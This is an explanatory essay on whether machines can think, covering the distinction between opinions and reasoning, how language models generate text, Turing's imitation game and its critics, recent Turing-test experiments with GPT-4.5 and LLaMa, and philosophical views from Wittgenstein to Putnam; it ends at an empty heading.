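# Whether machines can be said to think: Turing's question, holding opinions and reasoning

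## What the question asks, and the terms needed to discuss it

Whether machines can think is a question in the philosophy of mind. Much of the modern discussion goes back to the English mathematician Alan Turing, who in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator, seeing only typed answers, must tell a machine from a human being. The original question is difficult partly because the verb "think" is used in more than one way. "She thinks the bridge is safe" means that she has an opinion, which she may have held for years and still holds when she is asleep. "She is thinking about whether the bridge is safe" means that she is doing something now, which takes time, can be interrupted, and may come to nothing. The second sentence also suggests that she has not made up her mind.

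A machine might hold an opinion without reasoning, or the reverse. Suppose that a controller beside a bridge stores a record that the bridge is safe, and for months raises a barrier for every lorry because of that record. The controller works nothing out, so if anything about it deserves the word "thinks", it is the lasting state that governs the barrier. Now suppose that an engineer's program checks the load on each girder, prints a verdict and erases its memory. The program has done something like working out, but after the run nothing in the machine takes the bridge to be safe or unsafe. Most people would say that neither device thinks, and they are probably right. But the devices fall short in different ways, so evidence that a machine works things out is not in itself evidence that it holds anything to be so, or vice versa.

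### Opinions, judgements and inferences

An opinion, or belief, is a lasting state of taking something to be so. Philosophers use "belief" very broadly, without implying either faith or doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) counts among our beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Everyday use is narrower and less consistent. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that "I believe that" often signals a faith-like conviction, but at other times signals that the speaker is unsure.

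The content of an opinion is how things have to be for the opinion to be true. An English speaker who thinks that snow is white and a German speaker who thinks "Schnee ist weiss" have opinions with the same content. A third person might doubt that content, or hope it is true, without believing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that an opinion is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, and false otherwise. False opinions are still opinions. In an example from the philosopher Katja Maria Vogt's *Do AIs have beliefs?* (2024), Sara can believe that there is a class on AI in the autumn whether or not there is one. So the fact that a machine often gets things wrong doesn't show that it has no opinions.

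A disposition is a standing tendency to act or respond in certain ways in certain circumstances. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, even when it is dry. Opinions are like dispositions at least in that they persist when nothing is happening. A man may think plaid ties are hideous for thirty years, even though he thinks about them only when he sees one. Philosophers disagree about whether his opinion is just a collection of such tendencies or something stored in him that explains them.

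A judgement, by contrast, is an event: the making up of one's mind that something is so. A juror who has wavered for two days and then settles it that the witness lied has made a judgement, and the opinion that starts at that moment may outlast the trial by decades. (Some writers use the word more loosely, for any passing thought that something is so, including one that merely brings an old opinion back to mind.)

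An inference is a single step from premises to a conclusion. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) gives the example of moving from the belief that it rained last night to the belief that the ground is wet. In such a step, the reasons for the premise typically become reasons for the conclusion. In association, one thought brings on another because the two have occurred together in the past, and neither supports the other. The thought of rain may bring on the thought of a grandmother, for example, because she always carried an umbrella. Reasoning is a longer process, spread over time, in which someone moves from some thoughts to others to settle a question. The woman at the bridge reads that a girder has rusted, infers that it has lost a tenth of its thickness, infers from this that it can still carry the traffic, and judges that the bridge is safe, an opinion she holds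 from then on.

### Which machines

"Machine" is almost as hard to define as "think". Turing wanted to allow any engineering technique, including experimental methods that left the builders unable to describe satisfactorily how their machine worked, and to exclude human beings born in the usual way. He found it hard to write a definition that did all this, so he allowed only digital computers.

He explained these by starting from a "human computer", a clerk who calculates on paper by following a book of rules and has no authority to depart from them. The machine's store serves as both the paper and the rule book. Its executive unit carries out individual operations, such as multiplication, and its control ensures that instructions are followed correctly and in the right order. One instruction might be to add the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302 and put the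 result back in 4302. This could be coded as 6809430217, where the final 17 specifies the operation. Other instructions make the next step depend on what the store contains. For example, the machine might be told to go to the instruction in position 6707 if position 4505 holds a zero, and otherwise to continue in order. A short table of such instructions can produce a very long calculation, because the machine can repeat the same steps until some condition holds. Programming a machine means putting the appropriate table of instructions into it.

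A digital computer with enough storage and speed can, with the right program, mimic any other machine that moves in distinct steps from one definite state to another. Turing could therefore discuss digital computers in general rather than a particular one. He asked explicitly about imaginable computers, not the ones that existed in 1950. Whether some machine could think is still a separate question from whether the machines now in use do. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that machines can think, at least in principle, but devote their article to the harder question of language models.

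A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetical units, that developers have trained to predict the next piece of a text. It runs on digital computers using a program in Turing's sense, but the program specifies little more than which numbers to multiply and add. Models of the same design differ so much because they have different weights, the numbers used in these calculations, of which there may be many billions. Developers don't write the weights themselves; a computer sets them during training. It gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction with the piece that came next, and shifts each weight very slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers then usually train the network further, often using people's ratings of its replies, to answer questions,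 follow instructions and solve problems. They can read every weight and still be unable to say why the model gives a particular answer, which is more or less the situation Turing wanted to allow for.

The model produces an answer piece by piece. Its pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given all the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one to come next:

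P(next token | tokens so far; weights)

After "The inspector said that the bridge was", the network might give "safe" a probability of 0.4, "closed" 0.2, and thousands of other tokens very small shares of the rest. The surrounding software picks a token, usually by a random draw that favors likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the lengthened text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Because of the draw, the same question can get different answers on different occasions, and anyone who credits a model with opinions has to account for that.

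Besides the token it predicts, the formula contains the context and the weights. The context is the text so far: the user's question, any instructions or documents that came with it, and whatever the model has already written. It changes with every token. The weights ordinarily stay fixed while the model answers, and they are the same for every user of that model. If a language model has anything as lasting as an opinion, then, the weights are the natural place to look for it, although a model can also take up a claim from the context and rely on it until the conversation ends. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, reports the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's distinction between the model, a mathematical device for generating likely text, and the system that contains it, such as ChatGPT. Such a system may save notes from one conversation and add them to the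 context of the next, and so retain information that is not in the weights.

A correct description of each small step in this mechanism doesn't settle whether the steps together amount to thinking. Rapaport cites critics who call a language model a "super-autocomplete". They have a point, because the most likely continuation may not be the true one. People may well write "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk", for example. But Rapaport also remarks that a human brain, described at the same level, is a system for firing neurons, and almost nobody concludes from this that our words mean nothing.

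Many recent models write a good deal of text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before their final answer. OpenAI released an early model trained to do this, o1-preview, in September 2024. In a trace, the model may break a problem into parts, try a method, or go back and correct an earlier line. The trace becomes part of the context, so the final answer can depend on it. If a language model does anything that takes time in the way that thinking about the bridge takes time, writing a trace is the obvious candidate. But calling the trace "reasoning" doesn't prove that the model reasons. Engineers also call the running of a trained model "inference", though, as Gottlieb and colleagues point out, whether that process really involves inference is part of what is in dispute.

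### Consciousness and performance

People often treat whether a machine thinks and whether it is conscious as the same question. A conscious machine would have experiences, so it would feel pain rather than merely react to damage. Human opinions give some reason to separate the two questions, because an adult thinks about only a few of their opinions at any moment but still holds the rest. Gottlieb and colleagues go further and assume that thinking itself can be entirely nonconscious. Vogt recommends beginning with belief because it is the more pedestrian topic, and gives the example of a hunting cat that believes there is a mouse over there. We can argue about whether the cat really believes this without first having a theory of what it feels like to be a cat.

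This reasoning shows only that a conscious being can have opinions that are not conscious at the time. It doesn't show that a being without consciousness could have opinions, and some philosophers deny that it could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smithies holds that to believe something is to feel conviction about it or to be disposed to feel it. On this view, the man with views on plaid ties still has them while he sleeps, because he would feel the conviction if the subject came up. A machine, even one that talks sensibly, would have no beliefs if it never felt anything.

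Performing a task well is also different from thinking. Rapaport notes that a model that passes medical school tests does not necessarily give good medical advice. Even success at a task that requires inference may not show that the performer infers anything. Gottlieb and colleagues use the example of human vision. Seeing how things lie in space requires inference from ambiguous evidence, but that inference takes place in the early visual system, and we do not say that the person has drawn a conclusion just by looking. Bad performance does not show an absence of thinking either. A mathematics teacher who marks a pupil's inference as incorrect still recognises that the pupil made one.

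Some philosophers reject this separation too. Daniel Dennett held that having beliefs is just behaving in a pattern that an observer can predict fairly simply by attributing beliefs and desires to the system and expecting it to act rationally on them. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would therefore have beliefs, for instance that its opponent will not give up a rook for a pawn. On such a view, the right sort of performance is what having opinions amounts to, not merely a sign of it. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, also tie thinking to performance, but they do so to deny that ChatGPT thinks. They argue that thinkers are by nature rational, and that ChatGPT, if it thought, would not be responding correctly to its evidence. Consciousness and performance can be set aside at the start for clarity, but someone who holds one of these views will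 want to bring them back in.

There are four possible answers for any given kind of machine. It may both hold opinions and reason. It may do only one of these; Gottlieb and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that language models, if they have mental states at all, move from one to the next by association alone. It may do neither, as Stoljar and Zhang conclude about ChatGPT. Or the question may not have a clear enough meaning to be answered. Turing thought this of the original wording, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

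## Turing's imitation game and what it was meant to replace

Turing objected to starting on "Can machines think?" by defining "machine" and "think" according to common usage. If usage fixes their meanings, he argued, it is hard to avoid concluding that we should answer the question with a survey, such as a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. A poll in 1950 would also have had a predictable result. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, quotes an Oxford dictionary of the period that contrasted a machine with a being that has "life, consciousness and will". By that usage, "thinking machine" is close to a contradiction, whatever engineers might build.

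The argument is slightly hasty, because asking people how they use "think" is different from asking them whether machines do it. A dictionary-maker can learn from ordinary speakers what "poisonous" means and still need a chemist to find out whether a particular mushroom is poisonous. So Turing could have taken a definition from usage and left the answer to experiment. His worry is better founded if usage already includes an assumption about machines, as the dictionary entry suggests. He avoided the problem by offering no definition and substituting a question that he described as closely related to the original and relatively unambiguous.

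### The rules and the forecast

In its first form, the imitation game is played by three people, with no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and asks questions to work out which is which. A tries to make C identify them wrongly. If C asks about the length of his hair, he may claim that it is shingled, a women's style of the time, with strands about nine inches long. B tries to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that C shouldn't listen to him, but this doesn't help, because A can type the same thing. All answers are typed, ideally on a teleprinter, so that C can't judge by voice.

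A machine then takes A's part. Turing replaces "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, points out that the man's performance sets the standard for the machine's. If men fooled interrogators in four games out of ten, a machine would have to do about as well.

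Turing described more than one version of the game. When he first introduces the machine, B is still a woman, and some readers have concluded that the machine has to pass as a woman. A few pages later, B is a man. Copeland thinks Turing wanted only an imitation of a human being, partly because Turing said in 1952 that the machine must pretend to be a man. Gonçalves finds four pairings in the paper, including one in which a digital computer imitates another machine. The computer is bound to do well at that, because with the right program it can mimic other machines of its kind.

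Turing believed that in about fifty years, around 2000, it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The Manchester computer of 1950 had a capacity of about 165,000 binary digits, and Turing put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9. An interrogator who guessed would be right half the time, so the forecast allows interrogators to do clearly better than chance. Turing also predicted how people would use the word "think" by then. The forecast doesn't replace the comparison with the man and the woman as the standard for playing well.

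### What the questions examine

In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, which is what a person gets by forgetting to carry into the hundreds column. Later in the paper, he considers the claim that an interrogator could identify a machine by its accuracy at arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the interrogator.

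The question concerns working something out, but the interrogator sees only a delay and a number. One would expect the same from a person adding on paper or from a machine that found the true sum at once and then calculated a mistake a person might make. Such a machine would be calculating, though not in the way the interrogator imagines.

A chess question in the same series has a correct answer. The interrogator has only a king, on K1, and the witness has a king on K6 and a rook on R1. After fifteen seconds the witness moves the rook to R8 and announces mate. The rook attacks along the back row while the witness's king covers the three squares in front, so the interrogator's king cannot escape. A beginner would have to work this out in steps, but an experienced player might recognise the pattern at a glance, so the right move doesn't show that the witness made any inferences at the time.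 The witness can also decline some questions. When asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, Turing's witness says that he never could write poetry.

The longest sample dialogue is an oral examination, or viva voce. Turing remarks that examiners already play the game without B to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His imaginary witness has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then gets the witness to agree that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, is in a way a reminder of Christmas, and suggests that he wouldn't mind being compared to Christmas, which is a winter's day. The witness replies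 that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

To answer these questions, the witness has to give opinions and reasons for them. The witness has rejected "spring" because of the metre, so when the examiner proposes a word that fits the metre, the witness needs a new reason to reject it. When the examiner finds a counterexample to that reason, the witness has to explain why it doesn't count. A memorised lecture on Shakespeare would be of little use here. The exchange is also better evidence of reasoning than the addition, because we can check whether each reply supports the opinion being challenged. We can't tell from it whether the witness held the opinion before the examiner asked, or will still hold it next week.

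### Jefferson's objection from consciousness

The sonnet came from Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where Turing also worked. In a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons in June 1949, Jefferson said he would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, not "by the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had written it. He said no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse. It could only signal such feelings artificially, which he called an easy contrivance.

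Jefferson's argument has two premises: that anything that thinks as we do writes because of what it feels and is aware of having written, and that no mechanism feels anything. It follows that no mechanism thinks as we do, even if it writes good sonnets. Gonçalves reports in *Can machines think?*, an earlier historical study, that Jefferson drew partly on physiology. Jefferson thought nobody could explain animals or people by studying their nerves in isolation, because hormones complicate their behaviour and emotion affects their thought.

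Turing took the objection to be about evidence. If nothing a machine writes could show that it thinks, the only way to be sure would be to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same standard, each of us could know only that we ourselves think. Turing calls this the solipsist point of view and allows that it may be the most logical one. In practice, he says, we avoid endless argument by the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game sooner than become a solipsist. He also doubted that Jefferson would still speak of an "easy contrivance" if a machine could keep up answers like those in the viva. The phrase would suit a machine that contained a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on.

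Jefferson could have answered that, although he never observes another person's feelings directly, he has grounds for believing in them that don't extend to machines. Other people have brains, hormones and childhoods like his, and he knows from his own case that feelings go with these. So he could refuse to credit the machine with thought without doubting that other people think. Turing's reply works better against someone who accepts conversation as sufficient evidence of thought in people but says in advance that no conversation could be evidence of it in a machine. The reply barely addresses the premise about what thinking requires. Turing grants that there is some mystery about consciousness and says only that we needn't solve it before answering his question.

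The objection is also stronger for some thoughts than for others. A love poem written without feeling plausibly lacks something essential, but it is less plausible that thinking "a spring day" won't scan has to feel like anything, or that adding two numbers requires emotion. Jefferson's example suited his purpose, but it doesn't obviously generalise to every opinion or piece of reasoning.

Turing took another objection more seriously. A man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might do something that ought to be described as thinking, but lose the game because it is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", and answered only that the objection needn't trouble us if a machine can nevertheless play the game satisfactorily. That answer is fair, but it means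 we can't conclude from a machine's failure that it doesn't think.

### The broadcasts of 1951 and 1952

Turing returned to the subject in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast in May 1951. He argued that computers can mimic other machines, so if the brain is a machine whose behaviour we could in principle calculate, a large enough computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain. He acknowledged that nobody knew how to do the calculation, and that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued from quantum mechanics that it was impossible even in theory. He also acknowledged that existing computers were too small, probably by a factor of at least a hundred.

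Turing also said that our feeling of free will might be an illusion, or that we might have free will even though nothing in our behaviour shows it. In the second case, a machine that imitated a man perfectly would still be "a mere sham". He didn't know how we could ever decide between these alternatives, so he accepted that a perfect imitation might lack something important. In the same talk he said that the main problem was how to get a computer to imitate a brain, or, more briefly but less accurately, "to think".

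In January 1952 Turing took part in a radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Asked to define thinking, Turing said that if he had to, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He saw no need to agree on a definition, but thought they should separate the properties of a brain that they wanted to discuss from the ones they didn't, such as its having the consistency of cold porridge. He then suggested a test. He said it might be called a test of whether the machine thinks, but that it would be better to avoid begging the question and call the machines that pass "Grade A". He accepted that whether machines could pass was not the same question as whether they think, but said it seemed near enough for the purpose and raised much the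 same difficulties.

By then, a jury had replaced the lone interrogator. Its members had to judge many times, and sometimes they really were dealing with a man. To pass, the machine had to fool a considerable proportion of them. The result depended less on one interrogator's luck or gullibility, but the jurors no longer compared two witnesses directly.

Turing's predicted dates also changed. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, reports that in 1952 he expected it to take at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. This estimate need not contradict his 1950 forecast, which concerned five minutes of questioning and let the interrogator be right 70 per cent of the time. The estimate is harder to reconcile with his 1951 talk, in which he thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine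 could answer typed questions so well that it would be extremely difficult to guess whether a man was answering.

### Definition, evidence or argument

Three pieces of evidence count against the common view that Turing defined thinking as success in the game. At the start of the paper, he writes that he will replace the question "instead of attempting such a definition". He also admits that a thinking machine might fail the game, which would be impossible if success were the definition of thinking. In 1952 he refused to define thinking. The computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy nevertheless took him to be offering a definition in 1956, and Copeland quotes later writers who did the same. The paper's opening somewhat encourages this reading, because Turing discusses definitions and then immediately introduces a game.

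Copeland thinks Turing offered a sufficient condition: anything that plays the game satisfactorily thinks, though something may think without being able to play. Similarly, breathing spontaneously shows that a person is alive, but a person can be alive without doing so. This reading fits Turing's admission that a machine might fail the game and still think, and his phrase "our criterion for 'thinking'". Copeland adds that Turing needed the condition to hold only in the actual world. If so, he could ignore a merely conceivable machine that looks up every reply in an astronomically large store of ready-made answers. Turing's 1952 remarks fit less well, because someone who believed that passing is enough for thinking would have had little reason to call machines that pass "Grade A" to avoid begging the question.

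In *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976), the philosopher James Moor treated the game as a source of inductive evidence. On this view, a machine that plays well gives us good reason to believe that it thinks, as a person's behaviour does, but not proof, and we might change our minds if we learnt more about how it worked. Turing's comparison of the game with a viva best supports this reading, since examiners can learn from a viva whether a candidate understands, but can also be wrong. Turing never says what later discovery would make him withdraw a pass, so the reading is partly a revision of his proposal. It is probably the most useful version today, because it lets us ask how strong the evidence from a particular run of the game is.

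Proudfoot has argued that, for Turing, a machine's intelligence depends partly on how suitable people respond to it in suitable conditions, and not only on what goes on inside it. Her main text is a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that "the idea of 'intelligence' is itself emotional rather than mathematical". The later versions of the game also fit her reading well, since Turing wanted average interrogators and said that they should not be expert about machines. If the game were only meant to detect some inner process, one would expect him to want the best judges available. A weakness of the reading is that his word in 1948 was "intelligence". It may be reasonable to say that intelligence depends partly on the observer, as charm does, without saying the same about whether a machine has inferred one thing from another.

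Gonçalves argues that the paper should be read as part of an ongoing dispute. The physicist Douglas Hartree had insisted that computers only follow instructions. At a seminar in Manchester in October 1949, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi opposed the idea that a machine could represent the mind. Until then, Turing's favourite example of machine intelligence had been chess. Polanyi's later account suggests that he dismissed chess because its rules can be specified, so a machine can play it automatically. Within months Turing had switched to conversation. His surviving copy of Jefferson's lecture has pencil marks beside two passages, one demanding a sonnet and the other describing Descartes's proposal of 1637 that conversation would distinguish a human being from a machine. Turing read parts of the paper aloud to his friend Robin Gandy, who remembered it as "propaganda", written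 quickly and with enjoyment.

This evidence explains much about the paper, such as why it includes a sonnet. It is less useful for judging whether the game is a good test, because people can devise good tests during a quarrel. In the later article, Gonçalves goes further and argues that the game was a thought experiment and that nobody has ever carried out a real one. In a talk of about 1951, Turing said it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that it developed into a form intended in advance. Gonçalves concludes that a machine specially prepared for the game is not a valid player. But Turing also wrote of a machine "programmed for playing the game", and in 1952 he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. He seems to have disliked builders writing in the answers, but not to have minded the machine pretending to be human.

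### The game with language models

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run the game repeatedly, at first with one witness at a time, much as in the 1952 version. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they reported that interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 49.7 per cent of games when it used the most successful of several prompts, compared with 66 per cent for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported a controlled experiment in which the rates were 54 per cent for GPT-4 and 67 per cent for people.

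Turing's game of 1950 has two witnesses, a person and a machine, which probably makes it harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare them directly. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, cite two other studies, by Restrepo Echavarría and by Temtsin and colleagues, in which interrogators identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time under these rules. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator had five minutes to question a person and a machine on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator.

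The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. The language models all received a prompt telling them to convince the interrogator that they were human, and background information such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted nineteen-year-old who is interested in internet culture, uses some slang, leaves out full stops, mostly answers in fewer than five words and does not pretend to know a lot. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

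| Machine | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators can't reliably pick out the human, which means the machine wins about half its games or more. By this standard both models passed when they had the persona, and GPT-4.5 did significantly better than chance in both groups. Without the persona neither model passed reliably, because the undergraduates could tell both from people.

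Turing's forecast was much less demanding, since a machine would fulfil it by winning 30 per cent of its games. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa managed this overall even without the persona, though about a quarter of a century late. ELIZA won 27 per cent against the Prolific workers, which is uncomfortably close for a program that nobody seriously credits with thought. (The storage estimate was too low for machines of this kind. At sixteen binary digits each, LLaMa's 405 billion weights would take up about 6.5 × 10^12, thousands of times Turing's figure.)

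If the model and the people had been indistinguishable, interrogators would have chosen the model about half the time, not 73 per cent of the time. They evidently noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't explain the whole result, because the model had to seem more human than an actual person in each game. But if interrogators go by a stereotype of how people type, a model that fits the stereotype can beat a real person who doesn't. The reasons interrogators gave suggest this. The largest group, 27 per cent, concerned linguistic style, and some interrogators chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

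Gonçalves's complaint about special preparation also obviously applies to the persona. Jones and Bergen reply that it makes no real difference whether the success is credited to the prompt or the model, since developers could train a model to behave this way without such a prompt. They leave open whether interrogators would do better if they were experts, had money at stake, or had more than five minutes.

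### What a pass shows about opinions and reasoning

We usually find out what people think from what they tell us. In the imitation game this is a bad method, because the rules reward deception. The man who says that his hair is shingled doesn't think that it is. In the same way, if GPT-4.5 has any opinions, its remarks about its life as a nineteen-year-old don't express them. Of course, a man who deceives well must have other opinions, for instance about how women wear their hair and what the interrogator expects. One could argue that a machine that deceives well must have them too. But we already know that the man has opinions and are only asking which ones. In the machine's case we are asking whether it has any, and a talent for producing the right sort of text doesn't settle that without some further account of what an opinion is. (John Searle's Chinese room argument turns on the same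 gap.)

Opinions also last over time, and these games were too short to test for that. The median game in the 2025 experiment had eight messages and took 4.2 minutes. A model could contradict itself in the next game without any interrogator finding out, and would be expected to if it were given a different persona. An examiner who wanted evidence of opinions would do better to ask the same question again on another day, in different words.

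We learn even less about reasoning from the experiment. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They also couldn't learn much from how long a witness took to reply, because the software delayed each of the machine's messages according to its length, to mimic typing, and added a random delay to imitate thinking. A witness with this persona could also avoid a difficult question by being brief and not very well informed, much as Turing's witness avoided writing a sonnet. Five minutes of determined questioning like the viva's would be more informative, because a witness would have to defend an answer with reasons that an examiner could check. We'd still have to ask whether those reasons had anything to do with how the witness reached the answer.

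Losing the game is no better as evidence. GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games without the persona and 73 per cent with it. Instructions about slang and punctuation probably didn't improve its reasoning or give it many more opinions about the world. They made it seem more like a person, and Jones and Bergen accept that the game fundamentally tests this and doesn't test intelligence directly. Interrogators who judged a witness human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate. So a machine can still lose by knowing too much, unless it hides some of its knowledge, as Turing suggested a machine would hide its accuracy at arithmetic.

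## Whether the answer is a fact about machines or a choice of words

Turing called the question of whether machines can think meaningless, but he predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* treats this as a prediction that the general public would have no qualms about using "thinking" to describe what computers do. But Turing expected both "the use of words" and "general educated opinion" to change, and either could change without the other. If everyone came to say that machines think, they might have learnt something about machines or only changed how they use the word.

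### Two changes in one forecast

Rapaport (2000), in *How to Pass a Turing Test*, explains the difference with the verb "fly". Planes fly, although they burn fuel and don't flap their wings. One explanation is that we stretched the word, which was a metaphor when people first applied it to planes and became so familiar that nobody now notices. We have since stretched it to balloons, which have no wings, and to spaceships, which don't travel in air. The other explanation is that we discovered that the physics of flight is the same for birds and planes, and that flapping, which people may once have thought essential, is not. Rapaport thinks both happened, and that the shared physics may be why the metaphor spread so easily.

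Rapaport's other example is "computer". In 1936 Turing used the word for a person who calculates. By 1950 he was writing of "digital computers" and "human computers", apparently because some readers still needed the adjective, and today the word almost never refers to a person. Rapaport thinks opinion changed along with usage, since people came to see computing as a function that various things could perform. But people stopped calling clerks computers without changing their minds about whether clerks compute.

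"Smartphone" is a clearer case of people using a word in a new way without changing their opinions. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that smartphones aren't really smart, and the name misleads hardly anyone. *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2024), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes how hard it is to avoid words like "know" and "think" when talking about AI, even for people who deny that they mean them literally. The words are useful for predicting what a chatbot will do and for describing its errors. Someone who says a chatbot "thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia" may only want the shortest description of a mistake. The post also asks what people who deny the literal meaning do mean, and many of them would probably struggle to answer.

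Opinion can also change while usage stays the same. We still say that the sun rises, centuries after educated people stopped believing that it moves round the earth. Similarly, psychologists might establish that some machine weighs evidence just as people do, and the public might accept this but still say that the machine "processes" rather than "thinks", out of habit or because they feel that "think" is a word for persons.

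One change can also cause the other. Rapaport mentions plants that release chemicals which prompt their neighbours to strengthen their defences. Some writers say that the plants "communicate", and Rapaport remarks that metaphors like this can become educated opinion. When they do, the new opinion is justified if biologists have found that the exchange works like other communication, but not if people have merely heard the word often enough to accept it.

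### The view that we have to decide

Some philosophers deny that whether machines can think is a question of fact. In the early 1930s Ludwig Wittgenstein said that the sentence "A machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as though we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. His *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is less dismissive. In section 281 he says that only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, can we say that it has sensations, sees, or is conscious. In section 359 he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and then whether we should call the human body such a machine. Section 360 opens with the protest that a machine surely can't think, which Wittgenstein says is not an empirical statement. We say only of human beings, and of what is like them, that they think. He adds that we also say it of dolls and perhaps of ghosts.

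The argument is that "machines can't think" expresses a rule about the word "think", not a discovery made by examining machines. The rule doesn't specify how much like a human being something has to be, because until recently nobody needed to know. That doesn't mean we can settle the question by redefining the word. When we regard people as thinking, we ask for their reasons, argue with them and blame them for carelessness, and a new definition wouldn't by itself make us treat machines that way. The remarks therefore support the claim that the question isn't empirical better than they support the claim that the answer is arbitrary.

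In *Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?* (1964), Hilary Putnam argued explicitly that the question calls for a decision, though he was writing about consciousness rather than thinking. He imagined robots whose psychology has the same structure as ours. One of them, Oscar, takes things to look red when we would, and this affects what he says and does as it would affect us. Putnam rejected every argument he considered that Oscar must lack consciousness. But he also held that neither the facts about Oscar nor the existing rules of our language oblige us to call him conscious. In his view, we have to decide whether to treat such robots as fellow members of our linguistic community. He favoured doing so, because he thought it as silly to discriminate against someone for having hard body parts as for the colour of their skin.

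The argument is harder to apply to thinking. If Oscar moves from evidence to conclusions by the same steps as we do, many people would say that he obviously reasons and that only the question about his experience remains. In that case, we don't need to make a decision about reasoning. Existing machines differ from Oscar in that we don't know how much their organisation has in common with ours, so there is a good deal to find out before we have to decide.

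The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1984 that the question whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. The linguist Noam Chomsky has used the same comparison to argue that the question is about whether to extend a word, not about a matter of fact. English speakers don't say that submarines swim, while the Russian verb *plavat'* covers both swimmers and ships. This difference in wording doesn't reflect a difference in what English and Russian speakers know about submarines.

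The comparison with submarines works because everyone agrees that they move through water and that a propeller drives them, so only the word "swim" is left to argue about. Applying it to thinking machines assumes that we already understand both machines and thinking well enough, and at present we don't.

If the answer is a choice of words, we can choose the words for their effects. Brogan, in *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots*, reports such a proposal from a researcher at Imperial College London, who is concerned that chatbots give people a compelling sense of talking to a fellow human. That is a good reason to speak carefully even if the answer is a fact about machines, because a word that is strictly true can still mislead listeners through what they infer from it.

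### The view that usage could be wrong

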